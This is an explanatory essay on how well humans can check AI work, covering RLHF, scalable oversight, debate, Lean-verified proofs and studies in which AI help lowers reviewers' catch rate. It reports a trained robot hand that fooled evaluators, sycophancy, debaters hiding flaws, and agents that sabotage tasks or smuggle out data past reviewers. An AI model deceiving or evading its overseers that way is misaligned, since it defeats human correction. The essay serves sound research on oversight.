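# Checkability as a matter of degree, and whether AI assistance can extend it step by step

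## What does it mean to check an AI system's work?

Checking an AI system's work means judging whether an answer, a computer program, a plan or other output is correct or good enough to use. People do this whenever they rely on an AI system, and developers depend on it when they build one, because human judgements of past outputs shape what a system will produce later. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues trace human judgement through every stage, from choosing the training data and learning people's preferences to auditing finished systems and overseeing them at work. If the person checking cannot tell good work from bad, someone acts on the bad work and later versions of the system learn to produce more of it.

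### How human judgements train a system

The simplest way to put human judgement into a machine-learning system is a label. A person looks at an example and records the right answer, such as that an email is spam, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the recorded ones. Labels suit tasks where people can state the right answer. For many tasks they can't, but they can still say which of two attempts is better, a judgement researchers call a preference.

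OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early demonstration in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. Every so often, a person watched two short video clips of its movements and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The program then searched for the reward function (a rule that scores each behaviour) that best explained the person's choices. It used those scores to train the robot by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. As the robot improved, the program showed the person new pairs of clips, selecting those for which its prediction of the better clip was least certain.

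The person made about 900 judgements in less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours in simulation. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip. The method helps here because people can easily recognise a backflip but find it hard to specify one.

The person does almost none of the scoring in this loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues), the technical paper behind the demonstration, reports that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A neural network called the "reward predictor" scored the rest (DeepMind, 2017). Developers of language models use the same loop, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and training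 pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) calls RLHF very effective when human evaluators can tell whether the behaviour is good or bad.

### Why a wrong judgement becomes a trained error

That condition can fail even on simple tasks. In the same 2017 work, the researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead moved between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw a flat image and approved, so training reinforced the pose. Because somebody had noticed the error by other means, OpenAI was able to fix it by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that people could judge depth.

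Such errors persist because a reward model learns what the judge approves of, which is only a proxy for quality. Suppose a language model can answer a hard question correctly, with an obvious mistake, or with a convincing mistake. If the judge rejects only the obvious mistake, the reward model gets no information to distinguish the other two answers. Training then doesn't favour the correct answer over the convincing mistake, and if convincing mistakes are easier to produce, they will become more common. Anyone who measures progress with the same judge will still see approval rise.

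Carelessness is a smaller worry than bias here. A rater who clicks the wrong button one time in ten adds noise, but with enough comparisons the correct clicks outweigh the wrong ones. If a rater always prefers the more confident reply, however, the reward model learns that preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists sycophancy among the common failures of RLHF, occurring where the preference data reward agreement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training against human approval removes the mistakes people catch, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

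*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an experiment in which human evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, although they had unlimited time to look for them. The experiment covered one task and one kind of error, so it doesn't show how often people miss errors in general, but summarising a passage is an ordinary task.

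Using another AI system as the judge makes judging cheaper but doesn't remove the difficulty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an economic shift from human feedback towards AI feedback, and argues that this weakens the case for treating human feedback as a reliable corrective. An AI judge also makes systematic errors, which the system being trained can learn just as it would learn a person's.

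### Producing an answer and judging one

Much of the hope for supervising capable AI systems rests on the observation that checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. Sudoku is the standard example. Solving a puzzle may take an hour of trial and error, but checking a completed grid takes only a minute or two. The checker confirms that the printed clues are unchanged and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. These checks show conclusively whether the solution is correct, and even someone who could never have solved the puzzle can carry them out. Bonato's *The P vs NP problem* uses Sudoku to introduce NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to verify once somebody has supplied them.

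In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Wei counts this asymmetry among the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning works well. Reinforcement learning needs scores for millions of attempts, and a quick, reliable check can provide them.

If a ministry asks an AI system how likely it is that a proposed tax will cut emissions by a fifth within ten years, the system can return "35%" in seconds. Judging that forecast properly takes ten years because, as Paleka and Sudhir (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, the truth that would settle a forecast lies in the future. Researchers who study long-range forecasting face this delay too: for *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 over horizons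 of 5, 10 and 25 years.

Waiting may not be enough either. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that imprecise wording often makes them hard to score. Even a precise forecast can become uncheckable in practice, for instance if the agency that measured the relevant quantity stops measuring it reliably. Testing a probability also takes more than one outcome. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is 35% and the event happens, a forecaster who said 35% scores (0.35 − 1)² ≈ 0.42, while one who said 65% scores (0.65 − 1)² ≈ 0.12. The less accurate forecaster therefore gets the better score on a single such question 35% of the time.

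Some partial checks don't require waiting for the outcome. Paleka and Sudhir test whether a system's forecasts fit together. For example, a system that gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election must be wrong somewhere. They found that consistency scores correlate with accuracy measured once outcomes are known, though a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be badly mistaken. One could also test the system on past questions whose answers are known, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after the supposed forecast date leaks into such tests in many ways, and that good test results are hard to extrapolate to real forecasting.

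The forecast is hard to check because its answer comes late. Other tasks never yield a clear answer. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria but can still be easy to judge. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define what makes it one. The difficult cases are what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and human judgement is also systematically flawed.

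Researchers disagree about how much work falls into that category. Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the 2017 backflip, claims in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as people intend) is much easier than generating it, so people could leave most of the generating to machines and concentrate on evaluation. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research is full of hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Their main example is inferring from laboratory tests how a system will behave once it is in use, which is fuzzy even though running the tests may be crisp work.

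### The leap from checkable to uncheckable tasks

Discussions of AI supervision usually divide tasks into those where people can judge the output and those where they cannot. Developers train a system on the first kind, confirm that it does well, and then trust it on the second. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so any confidence in it would have to come from the assistant's record on programs that people could read.

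Four terms recur in work on this leap. The most general is distribution shift, a difference between the tasks a system was trained or tested on and the tasks people then use it for. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that models often do much worse when the new material differs significantly from the old. For example, a model that learned to find mistakes in school essays may miss most of the mistakes in a commercial contract.

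A pseudo-label is a label that a model produces and developers treat as correct. Suppose doctors label a thousand X-rays, a model trained on those labels labels a hundred thousand more, and a second model is trained on both sets of labels. Most of the second model's training labels are then pseudo-labels, including any mistakes the first model made.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. Burns and colleagues introduced the term after seeing this happen when they trained GPT-4 on labels from a far smaller model with roughly GPT-2's ability. They suggest that a strong model may already have the relevant ability from its earlier training, in which case the weak labels need only indicate which ability to use. The strong model could also learn to copy the supervisor's errors.

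Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI to help people supervise systems whose work they could not judge alone. For example, when a program is too long for a reviewer to read in full, a second model might point out a suspicious line for the reviewer to examine. Some authors use the term for the problem of supervising such systems rather than for the methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

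Ansh, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, describes scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as different answers to the same problem. The first is meant to make the supervisor stronger, and the second is meant to get the student to learn the right lesson even from a weak supervisor. Ansh thinks researchers should mix the two freely.

Ansh also questions the assumption, often paired with the binary picture, that checkable tasks are the easy ones. Designing secure cryptography may be just as difficult as alignment research, and people may be better at judging it only because they have put far more work into it. If so, developers could train a system on difficult tasks that people judge well and hope that its good performance carries over to a different subject of similar difficulty. This may be easier to trust than generalization from easy tasks to hard ones, but it is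 still uncertain.

Nobody can see directly whether such a leap has succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI system that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests and is then used to design a new test that would reveal dishonesty. The tasks look alike, and skill at one might well transfer to the other. But measuring the transfer requires someone who can judge the new test, and if such a person existed, developers could have trained the system to design tests directly. The remaining options are to understand generalization well enough to predict it or to become better at judging.

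The line between tasks people can check and tasks they can't depends on the reviewer's time and tools. A reviewer with a week and good tools can judge programs that the same reviewer couldn't judge in ten minutes. If AI assistance can also move the line, developers have an alternative to training an assistant on tasks people can check and then trusting it on tasks they can't. They could train an assistant on tasks people can already check, use it to help people judge slightly harder tasks, train the next assistant on those, and continue. The question is whether many small steps can replace the single large one. Each step would require less trust, but would also rely on the assistant trained in the step before.

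## Is checkability fixed by the task or by the checker's time, tools and skill?

Whether a task is checkable depends on skill as well as time and tools. A chemist, for example, can judge a synthesis plan that a lawyer can't. It therefore makes little sense to call a task checkable without naming a checker, which here means whoever judges the AI system's output, together with the time, skill, tools and assistants they have.

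### A definition with two inputs

Let x be a task and r the checker's resources. The checker's accuracy, q(x, r), is the probability that someone with resources r reaches the correct verdict on an AI system's output for task x. Somebody also has to decide how much accuracy is enough. If τ (the Greek letter tau) is that threshold, the checkable range is the set of all tasks that reach it:

C(r, τ) = { x : q(x, r) ≥ τ }

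The boundary is the edge of this set, and it moves when either the resources or the threshold changes. A team that tolerates one wrong verdict in four has a wider checkable range than a team that tolerates only one in a hundred.

The measured value of q depends on how often the AI system is wrong. If the system is right 95% of the time, a checker who approves everything unread will also be right 95% of the time. On a test where half the outputs are wrong, the same checker scores 50%, which better reflects their ability.

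Suppose an AI system submits a 600-line change that adds automatic refunds to a shop's payment software. If a customer sends two refund requests within the same fraction of a second, a flaw in the change makes the shop pay both. Three kinds of review might go as follows. The accuracies are invented, and show how often each kind of review would reach the right verdict over many changes of this size.

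| Review | What the reviewer can do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Read the description, skim the code, spot obvious slips | 60% |
| One day | Follow each path a refund can take, try some unusual inputs | 80% |
| One week, with tests and a specialist | Simulate thousands of simultaneous requests, ask an expert in payment systems where such code usually breaks | 95% |

With a threshold of 90%, the same code change is outside the checkable range of the first two reviewers but inside that of the third. With a threshold of 75%, the day-long review is enough to check it.

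Some tasks are checkable or uncheckable whatever time, tools and skill the reviewer has. A corrected spelling mistake on the refund page falls inside all three ranges, while a prediction that automatic refunds will keep customers loyal for ten years falls outside them, because neither the tests nor the specialist can reveal much about it. So checkability also depends on the task, and the definition gives the familiar division into tasks people can check and tasks they can't when someone fixes r and τ without mentioning them.

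### What a review budget buys

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that scalable oversight is mainly for cases where an AI system takes too many actions for people to study each one at length, though they could understand any one of them given enough time. Better oversight methods then give a more accurate verdict for the same money, or the same accuracy for less. Shlegeris thinks people often misdescribe this purpose, because they usually present scalable oversight as a way to supervise an extremely powerful system whose actions have properties too subtle for any human to understand. Shlegeris accepts that this is part of its value but considers it less central.

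A company may be able to check any single action far more thoroughly than it can afford to check every action. Suppose it has $10 million a year for review, its AI agents take a million actions a year, and a reviewer costs $60 an hour. Each action then gets $10, or ten minutes of review. If the company spent the whole budget on one action, it could buy more than 80 working years of review. The effort a given action needs is somewhere between these extremes, and which problems reviewers will notice depends on the budget per action.

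This matters to Shlegeris because he expects much of the risk to come from early powerful systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it very plausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that escapes a review on a realistic budget, but implausible that the action would still escape detection if the developer spent its entire budget examining it.

In his own limiting case, an action is so subtle that a proper review would cost more than the whole AI project. Nobody will carry out that review, so it makes no practical difference whether it is impossible or just too expensive. An advocate of the binary picture can therefore still call such actions "uncheckable". The disagreement is about how many of the actions that worry people are of this kind.

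A company can also spread its money unevenly. In the example above, it could pick 1% of actions at random and spend $1,000 checking each one, which buys almost 17 hours. This may be a good bargain for training, especially if larger models learn more from each label, because developers could then buy fewer labels of much higher quality. But it protects poorly against a single disastrous action, since 99% of actions go unchecked.

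Shlegeris distinguishes two ways a review process can fall short even when each verdict is accurate enough. It can have low throughput, which means it delivers too few verdicts for a given budget, or high latency, which means each verdict takes too long to arrive. If a hundred reviewers each need a day per case, the throughput is a hundred cases a day and the latency is one day. Hiring a thousand more reviewers raises the throughput elevenfold but doesn't change the latency. Latency is a problem when an agent has to wait for approval before it acts, or when a model learns continuously from fresh verdicts during training. The ten-year forecast of a tax's effect on emissions is an extreme case, because spending more money can't make the outcome arrive sooner.

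### Skill against time and web access

A checker's time is easier to increase than their tools or skill, but it can be a poor substitute for skill. GPQA is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the question's field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely.

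Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. Outsiders with half an hour and web access scored about nine points above that, while specialists scored forty points above it. The gap is probably wider than on everyday material, because the question writers tried to write questions that a web search couldn't answer. The participants were also choosing an answer rather than judging one that an AI system had defended at length, so the percentages aren't direct measurements of q. The results still show that a person's training can matter far more than an extra half hour.

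In principle, a checker with enough time could also acquire skill: an outsider who spent five years studying organic chemistry would do much better on the chemistry questions. But no one can realistically spend years preparing to review one answer, so in practice skill is a separate resource from time. Skill also limits checking in research mathematics. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

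### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, software can now do part of an expert's checking. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in steps explicit enough for a computer to confirm that each follows from the ones before it. Once an ordinary proof has been translated into this form, a process called formalisation, someone who trusts the Lean software doesn't need to follow the argument. They only need to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means the same as the ordinary one, which may require reading a few lines rather than hundreds of pages.

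On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, 249 pages of results from an internal model, each with a Lean certificate. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a comment on the release from the company noze, shows how such a certificate changes who can say something useful. The company admitted that it had no standing to assess the results themselves, but thought it could discuss how OpenAI had guaranteed them.

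OpenAI's next large release, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a certificate in the form of a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers still had to find a specialist with time to check them.

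Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen more. A tired reader can easily miss a sign error, whereas Lean would stop at the next step because it would not follow. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some proofs in the unformalised majority would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

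Specialist attention was also in short supply. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. A specialist with a free month might be able to check many of these proofs, but there are hundreds of them and few such specialists. This is Shlegeris's throughput problem in a field where the standard of correctness is unusually clear. The release illustrates the tool's value but doesn't measure it, because that would require error rates for the formalised and unformalised results.

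Lean can extend the range this far only if someone formalises the proof, and AI systems have made that much less work. OpenAI said that its model spent about 88 hours on its September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours formalising and verifying it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*). By that account, formalising and verifying the proof added about a fifth to the time.

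The same proof also shows that the guarantee covers only the Lean code, so the certificate did not show that the accompanying paper was right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, compares the Lean proof with the paper and finds that they diverge. In one passage they take different factors out of the same expression, and the paper then relies on an earlier publication, whereas the Lean proof works out a bound directly. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a correct solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

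The guarantee doesn't cover novelty either. After the August release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A Lean certificate can't reveal this because it shows only that the conclusion follows. Checking a mathematical result therefore involves several tasks, and Lean greatly extends what people can check in one of them but changes the others little.

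Checkability also depends on whether the checker has access to the work. In late October OpenAI claimed to have a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematical foundations. It withheld the 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists examined them, so nobody else, however skilled, could check the proof until the committee released it.

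### Helpers that may be lying

A checker can benefit from a helper without trusting it. Leike points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that confirming a bug, once someone has named the faulty line and an input that breaks it, is much easier than finding it. The reviewer of the refund software might never think of simultaneous requests. If an assistant suggests sending two at once, the reviewer can try it and see what happens, whether or not the assistant is honest.

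Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require, offers exact results about how far a helper can extend what a checker can verify. The checker is a "verifier" that must work quickly, and the helper is a "prover" that has far more computing power but may lie. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square, rather than doubling with every added symbol.

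This verifier can settle the problems in P on its own. If a prover supplies an answer for it to check, it can settle those in NP, the class that includes Sudoku. If two provers take turns arguing for opposite answers, for as many rounds as the problem needs, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Nearly all researchers believe each class is larger than the one before, though nobody has proved it.

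With one statement a from Alice and one reply b from Bob, Alice wins a debate under perfect play exactly when

∃a ∀b : H(a, b) = 1

where H is the judge's verdict and 1 means "Alice is right". In words, Alice has some statement that survives every reply Bob could make. Longer debates add further alternating "there is" and "for every" terms, and each added pair lets the same judge settle problems that seem to be harder.

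Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, when the true number is 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but Alice must split her total into a count for the numbers below 500,000 and a count for the rest. At least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that count in the same way, Bob again picks a false part, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. Apart from addition and subtraction, the judge only has to test that number to know who lied.

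For precisely defined problems like this one, a single prover can be enough. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast verifier can also settle every problem in PSPACE by questioning one untrusted prover. Roughly, the verifier converts the computation into algebra and asks about randomly chosen points, where a lying prover can keep its answers consistent only by luck.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, stress that the single-prover theorem fails when a computation depends on human judgement. Nobody can convert "a careful lawyer would accept this contract clause" into algebra, so the verifier has to ask a lawyer. They show that competition between two provers makes up for the loss. One prover writes out the whole chain of reasoning, including every human judgement it relies on, and the other points to a step it considers false. The verifier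 then asks a person about that step. Under their assumptions, the number of human judgements the verifier must ask for stays constant however long the contract is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of the debate the verifier must read. For a computation of about a million elementary logical steps, the verifier reads at most 23 bits, with 20 identifying the disputed step and three giving the claimed values of its result and two inputs.

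Debate between two provers assumes that they have similar abilities and that one of them argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find these assumptions worrying and ask when a single prover could be enough, even with human judgement involved. They answer that one is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check the answers. If the result tolerates errors in 1% of them, the number of spot checks is some fixed multiple of a hundred, even if the full computation used millions of answers. An average of many readers' ratings is robust in this sense, but a contract often isn't. Brown-Cohen et al. mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions.

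All these theorems describe idealised provers and verifiers, and Irving and colleagues call their own complexity results only analogies. They add that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which has to be tested for each kind of question. For instance, a dishonest debater might hide a flaw in an argument so long that its opponent can't find it.

"AI Safety via Debate" includes a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The agents could select pixels but couldn't forge them, a protection that a human judge reading a written argument may not have.

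### When more resources don't help

Checkers can't always be ranked from weak to strong, because each of two checkers may be able to check something the other can't. If one checker has all the time, tools and skill that another has, and can safely ignore anything extra, the first can check everything the second can. Most comparisons don't meet that condition. For example, a programmer who knows Lean but little number theory can confirm that a formal proof runs without errors, but can't tell whether the theorem is new. A number theorist who has never used Lean may recognise at once that the result appeared in a paper last year, yet miss a sign error on page 80.

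Changing the checker or the tools can make some tasks checkable and others no longer checkable, which complicates any plan to extend the range in steps. Suppose a company replaces two specialist reviewers with one generalist and an AI assistant. The new team may check longer programs than before but miss faults that one of the specialists would have recognised. Anyone claiming that the checkable range has grown therefore has to look for lost tasks as well as new ones.

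Shlegeris's account also assumes that a checker who spends longer on a task will get closer to the right verdict. This can fail when something in the output misleads the checker. Suppose a checker looks at an output several times, forms an independent impression each time, and goes with the majority. If each impression is right with probability 0.6, eleven looks give the right verdict about 75% of the time, and 101 looks about 98%. If the output is misleading enough to lower that probability to 0.4, eleven looks give the right verdict about 25% of the time, and 101 looks about 2%. Real impressions aren't independent, so extra looks would change the results less in both cases, but extra time still can't be relied on to correct a bias.

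Chen and colleagues suggest reducing errors in human judgement by rephrasing the question or taking the majority answer of several people, but asking more people doesn't help if they share a bias. The debate theorems have the same limit, because they treat the human's answer to each small question as the standard of correctness. If people are systematically wrong about those questions, even a perfect debate will reach the wrong conclusion. This seems most likely in fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

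The biased reviewer also gets no warning, because in the example above, impressions that are right 40% of the time agree with one another as much as impressions that are right 60% of the time. By the hundredth look both reviewers will feel sure, and the only way to tell which one is biased is to test them on outputs that someone has already checked by other means.

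## How far does AI assistance extend what people can check?

Researchers can test checkers on tasks whose right answers are already known. To find out what AI help adds, they give the same tasks to people with and without an assistant and compare how often each group is right.

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Later that year Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic asked people to answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. People with the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code. It outperformed individual human reviewers, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in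 *Human-AI Complementarity* that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Researchers have since tested people on more kinds of tasks, including spotting deception and refusing unsafe actions. They have also begun to separate the results for cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong, and the separate results are less encouraging than the totals.

### Catch rate and retention rate

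Suppose an AI system and a person both answer a set of questions. The catch rate, q0, is the probability that the person gives the right answer when the AI's answer is wrong. The retention rate, q1, is the probability that the person gives the right answer when the AI's answer is right. If the AI is right on a fraction a of the questions, the person's overall accuracy is

q = a × q1 + (1 − a) × q0

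Someone who copies every answer from the AI has a retention rate of 100%, a catch rate of zero and the same accuracy as the AI, a. As the AI improves, that person's accuracy rises with it, so copying becomes harder to distinguish from good checking by accuracy alone.

Overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 AI outputs, of which 500 are faulty. Its reviewers catch 80% of the faulty outputs and accept 90% of the sound ones, so they are right 89.5% of the time. With an AI assistant, they accept 95% of the sound outputs but catch only 40% of the faulty ones. Their overall accuracy rises to about 92%, but they now approve 300 faulty outputs instead of 100, and the share of approved outputs that are faulty rises from 1.2% to 3.2%. Accuracy improves because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones 19 to 1, so accepting one percentage point more of the sound outputs offsets catching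 19 points fewer of the faulty ones.

For oversight, the catch rate usually matters more, because approving faulty work lets the fault into use and into training, while rejecting sound work mostly wastes time. The catch rate also measures what the human reviewer contributes, since the company would have got the right answer without a reviewer whenever the AI was right.

A high catch rate means little on its own. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always contradicts the AI catches every error, and someone who tosses a coin catches half. So it helps to also look at the average of the two rates, which is the accuracy the person would have on a test where half the AI's answers were wrong.

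Catch rates also depend on the type of question. On a question with four options, a person may realise that the AI is wrong but choose another wrong option, which counts as a miss even though the suspicion could have been useful. This makes catch rates from different experiments hard to compare directly. Comparing aided and unaided checking on the same questions is more informative.

### A lower catch rate with help

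Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both rates on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people through Prolific, a service that pays study participants. Many of the questions resemble real oversight work, such as deciding whether an AI system's message is deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, or whether an AI agent has sabotaged its task. At least three people judged each question in each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the human verdict.

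Some people worked unaided. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The researchers put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from simply deferring to its top choice. Another group worked with Gemini 3 Flash, which divided each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Gemini then either divided the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

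| Help | Compared with | Catch rate | Retention rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 36.7% | about 76% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 20.6% | about 84% | 61.7% |
| None | Gemini | 36.2% | about 78% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks | Gemini | 21.8% | about 89% | 64.5% |

The retention rates in the table follow from the published shares of right and wrong answers. Unaided people have two slightly different catch rates because Sonnet and Gemini got different questions wrong.

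Seeing candidate answers hardly changed people's overall accuracy. Out of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet got 347 wrong. People answered about 127 of those correctly without help, but only about 71 with it. On the 653 that Sonnet got right, people answered about 498 correctly without help and about 546 with it. The losses and gains nearly cancel, so anyone looking only at the total would conclude that the help made little difference.

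Subtasks would even show a modest gain of two points. But if the two rates stayed the same on a test where half of Gemini's answers were wrong, subtasks would lower accuracy from about 57% to 55.5%. Whether the help improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong, which people often don't know in real use.

On the household-robot questions, unaided people correctly refused 89.7% of the unsafe detailed plans. People given candidate answers refused 81.2%, and people given subtasks refused 84.9%, but both groups were more accurate than unaided people on safe plans. The direction of the change matters because a reviewer who follows the AI more closely blocks fewer harmless plans but lets through more dangerous ones. However, only 11 people made the unaided judgements on this dataset, so their individual habits may have influenced the comparison.

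A second AI system would often not have supplied the lost corrections. Shi and colleagues found that human errors correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). On seven of the eight datasets, unaided people corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate overall. A less accurate judge can therefore be more useful if its mistakes are different. Help that moves people towards the AI's answers reduces this advantage.

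### How much weight the comparison can bear

The experiment doesn't establish that the help caused the fall. Shi and colleagues collected data for the three conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so one group may have had more careful or experienced people. They also used a different model for each kind of help, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between candidate answers and subtasks comes from the model.

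Another problem is that the AI counts as right or wrong based on the answer Sonnet or Gemini gave in a separate benchmark run, not on the advice a particular person saw. For two of the datasets, the benchmarked models could search the web and the assistants couldn't. An assistant could therefore give bad advice on a question the AI is counted as getting right, and some of the resulting errors would affect the retention rate.

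The answer key may also be wrong in places. The researchers required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be accurate, so up to 10% could be wrong. In one transcript from the sabotage dataset, they found that the agent had smuggled out data as the AI described, although people with help had seemed to trust the AI's verdict of "suspicious" too much. The label seems to have recorded whether the sabotage succeeded. On such a question, a person who accepts the AI's correct answer is counted as misled, so errors in the key could account for part of the fall in the catch rate.

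Small details of data handling also had large effects. On one dataset, the unaided group at first looked stronger because about seven people had answered each question, compared with three in the aided groups, and a vote among seven is usually more accurate. On another, the software silently discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because people had typed them in the wrong format, but almost none of the answers given with subtasks, which created most of the apparent advantage for subtasks. Shi and colleagues found and corrected both problems, but details like these can easily create or erase a difference of one or two points in overall accuracy.

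A fall of 14 to 16 points in the catch rate is harder to explain away, especially as it appeared with two models and two kinds of help. The catch rate also fell, by 12.6 and 10.8 points, when the researchers looked at individual judgements and gave each dataset equal weight. The size of the fall in ordinary use is much less certain, because the researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that there would be errors to catch, and the participants were crowd workers. Specialists checking routine work might behave quite differently.

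### What a suggested answer does to a judgement

In an earlier experiment, many of the same researchers found a gain in accuracy (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*). They assembled 1,886 questions covering factual knowledge, long texts, reasoning and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and 420 people supplied the unaided answers. The researchers offered help on 191 questions on which the AI was least sure, because a company with few reviewers would probably send them questions like these. They kept 122 of the 191 for the final analysis.

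People saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. The accuracy of individual answers rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the 37.7% that GPT-5-mini scored alone. About two-thirds of the improvement came from the 46 questions that the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy (the retention rate) rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. People could have contributed most on the other 76 questions, but their accuracy there (the catch rate) went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

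The gain from the suggestions also shrinks when several people vote. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, or four more correct answers out of 122. Asking more people apparently provides some of the same benefit that the suggestions gave individuals.

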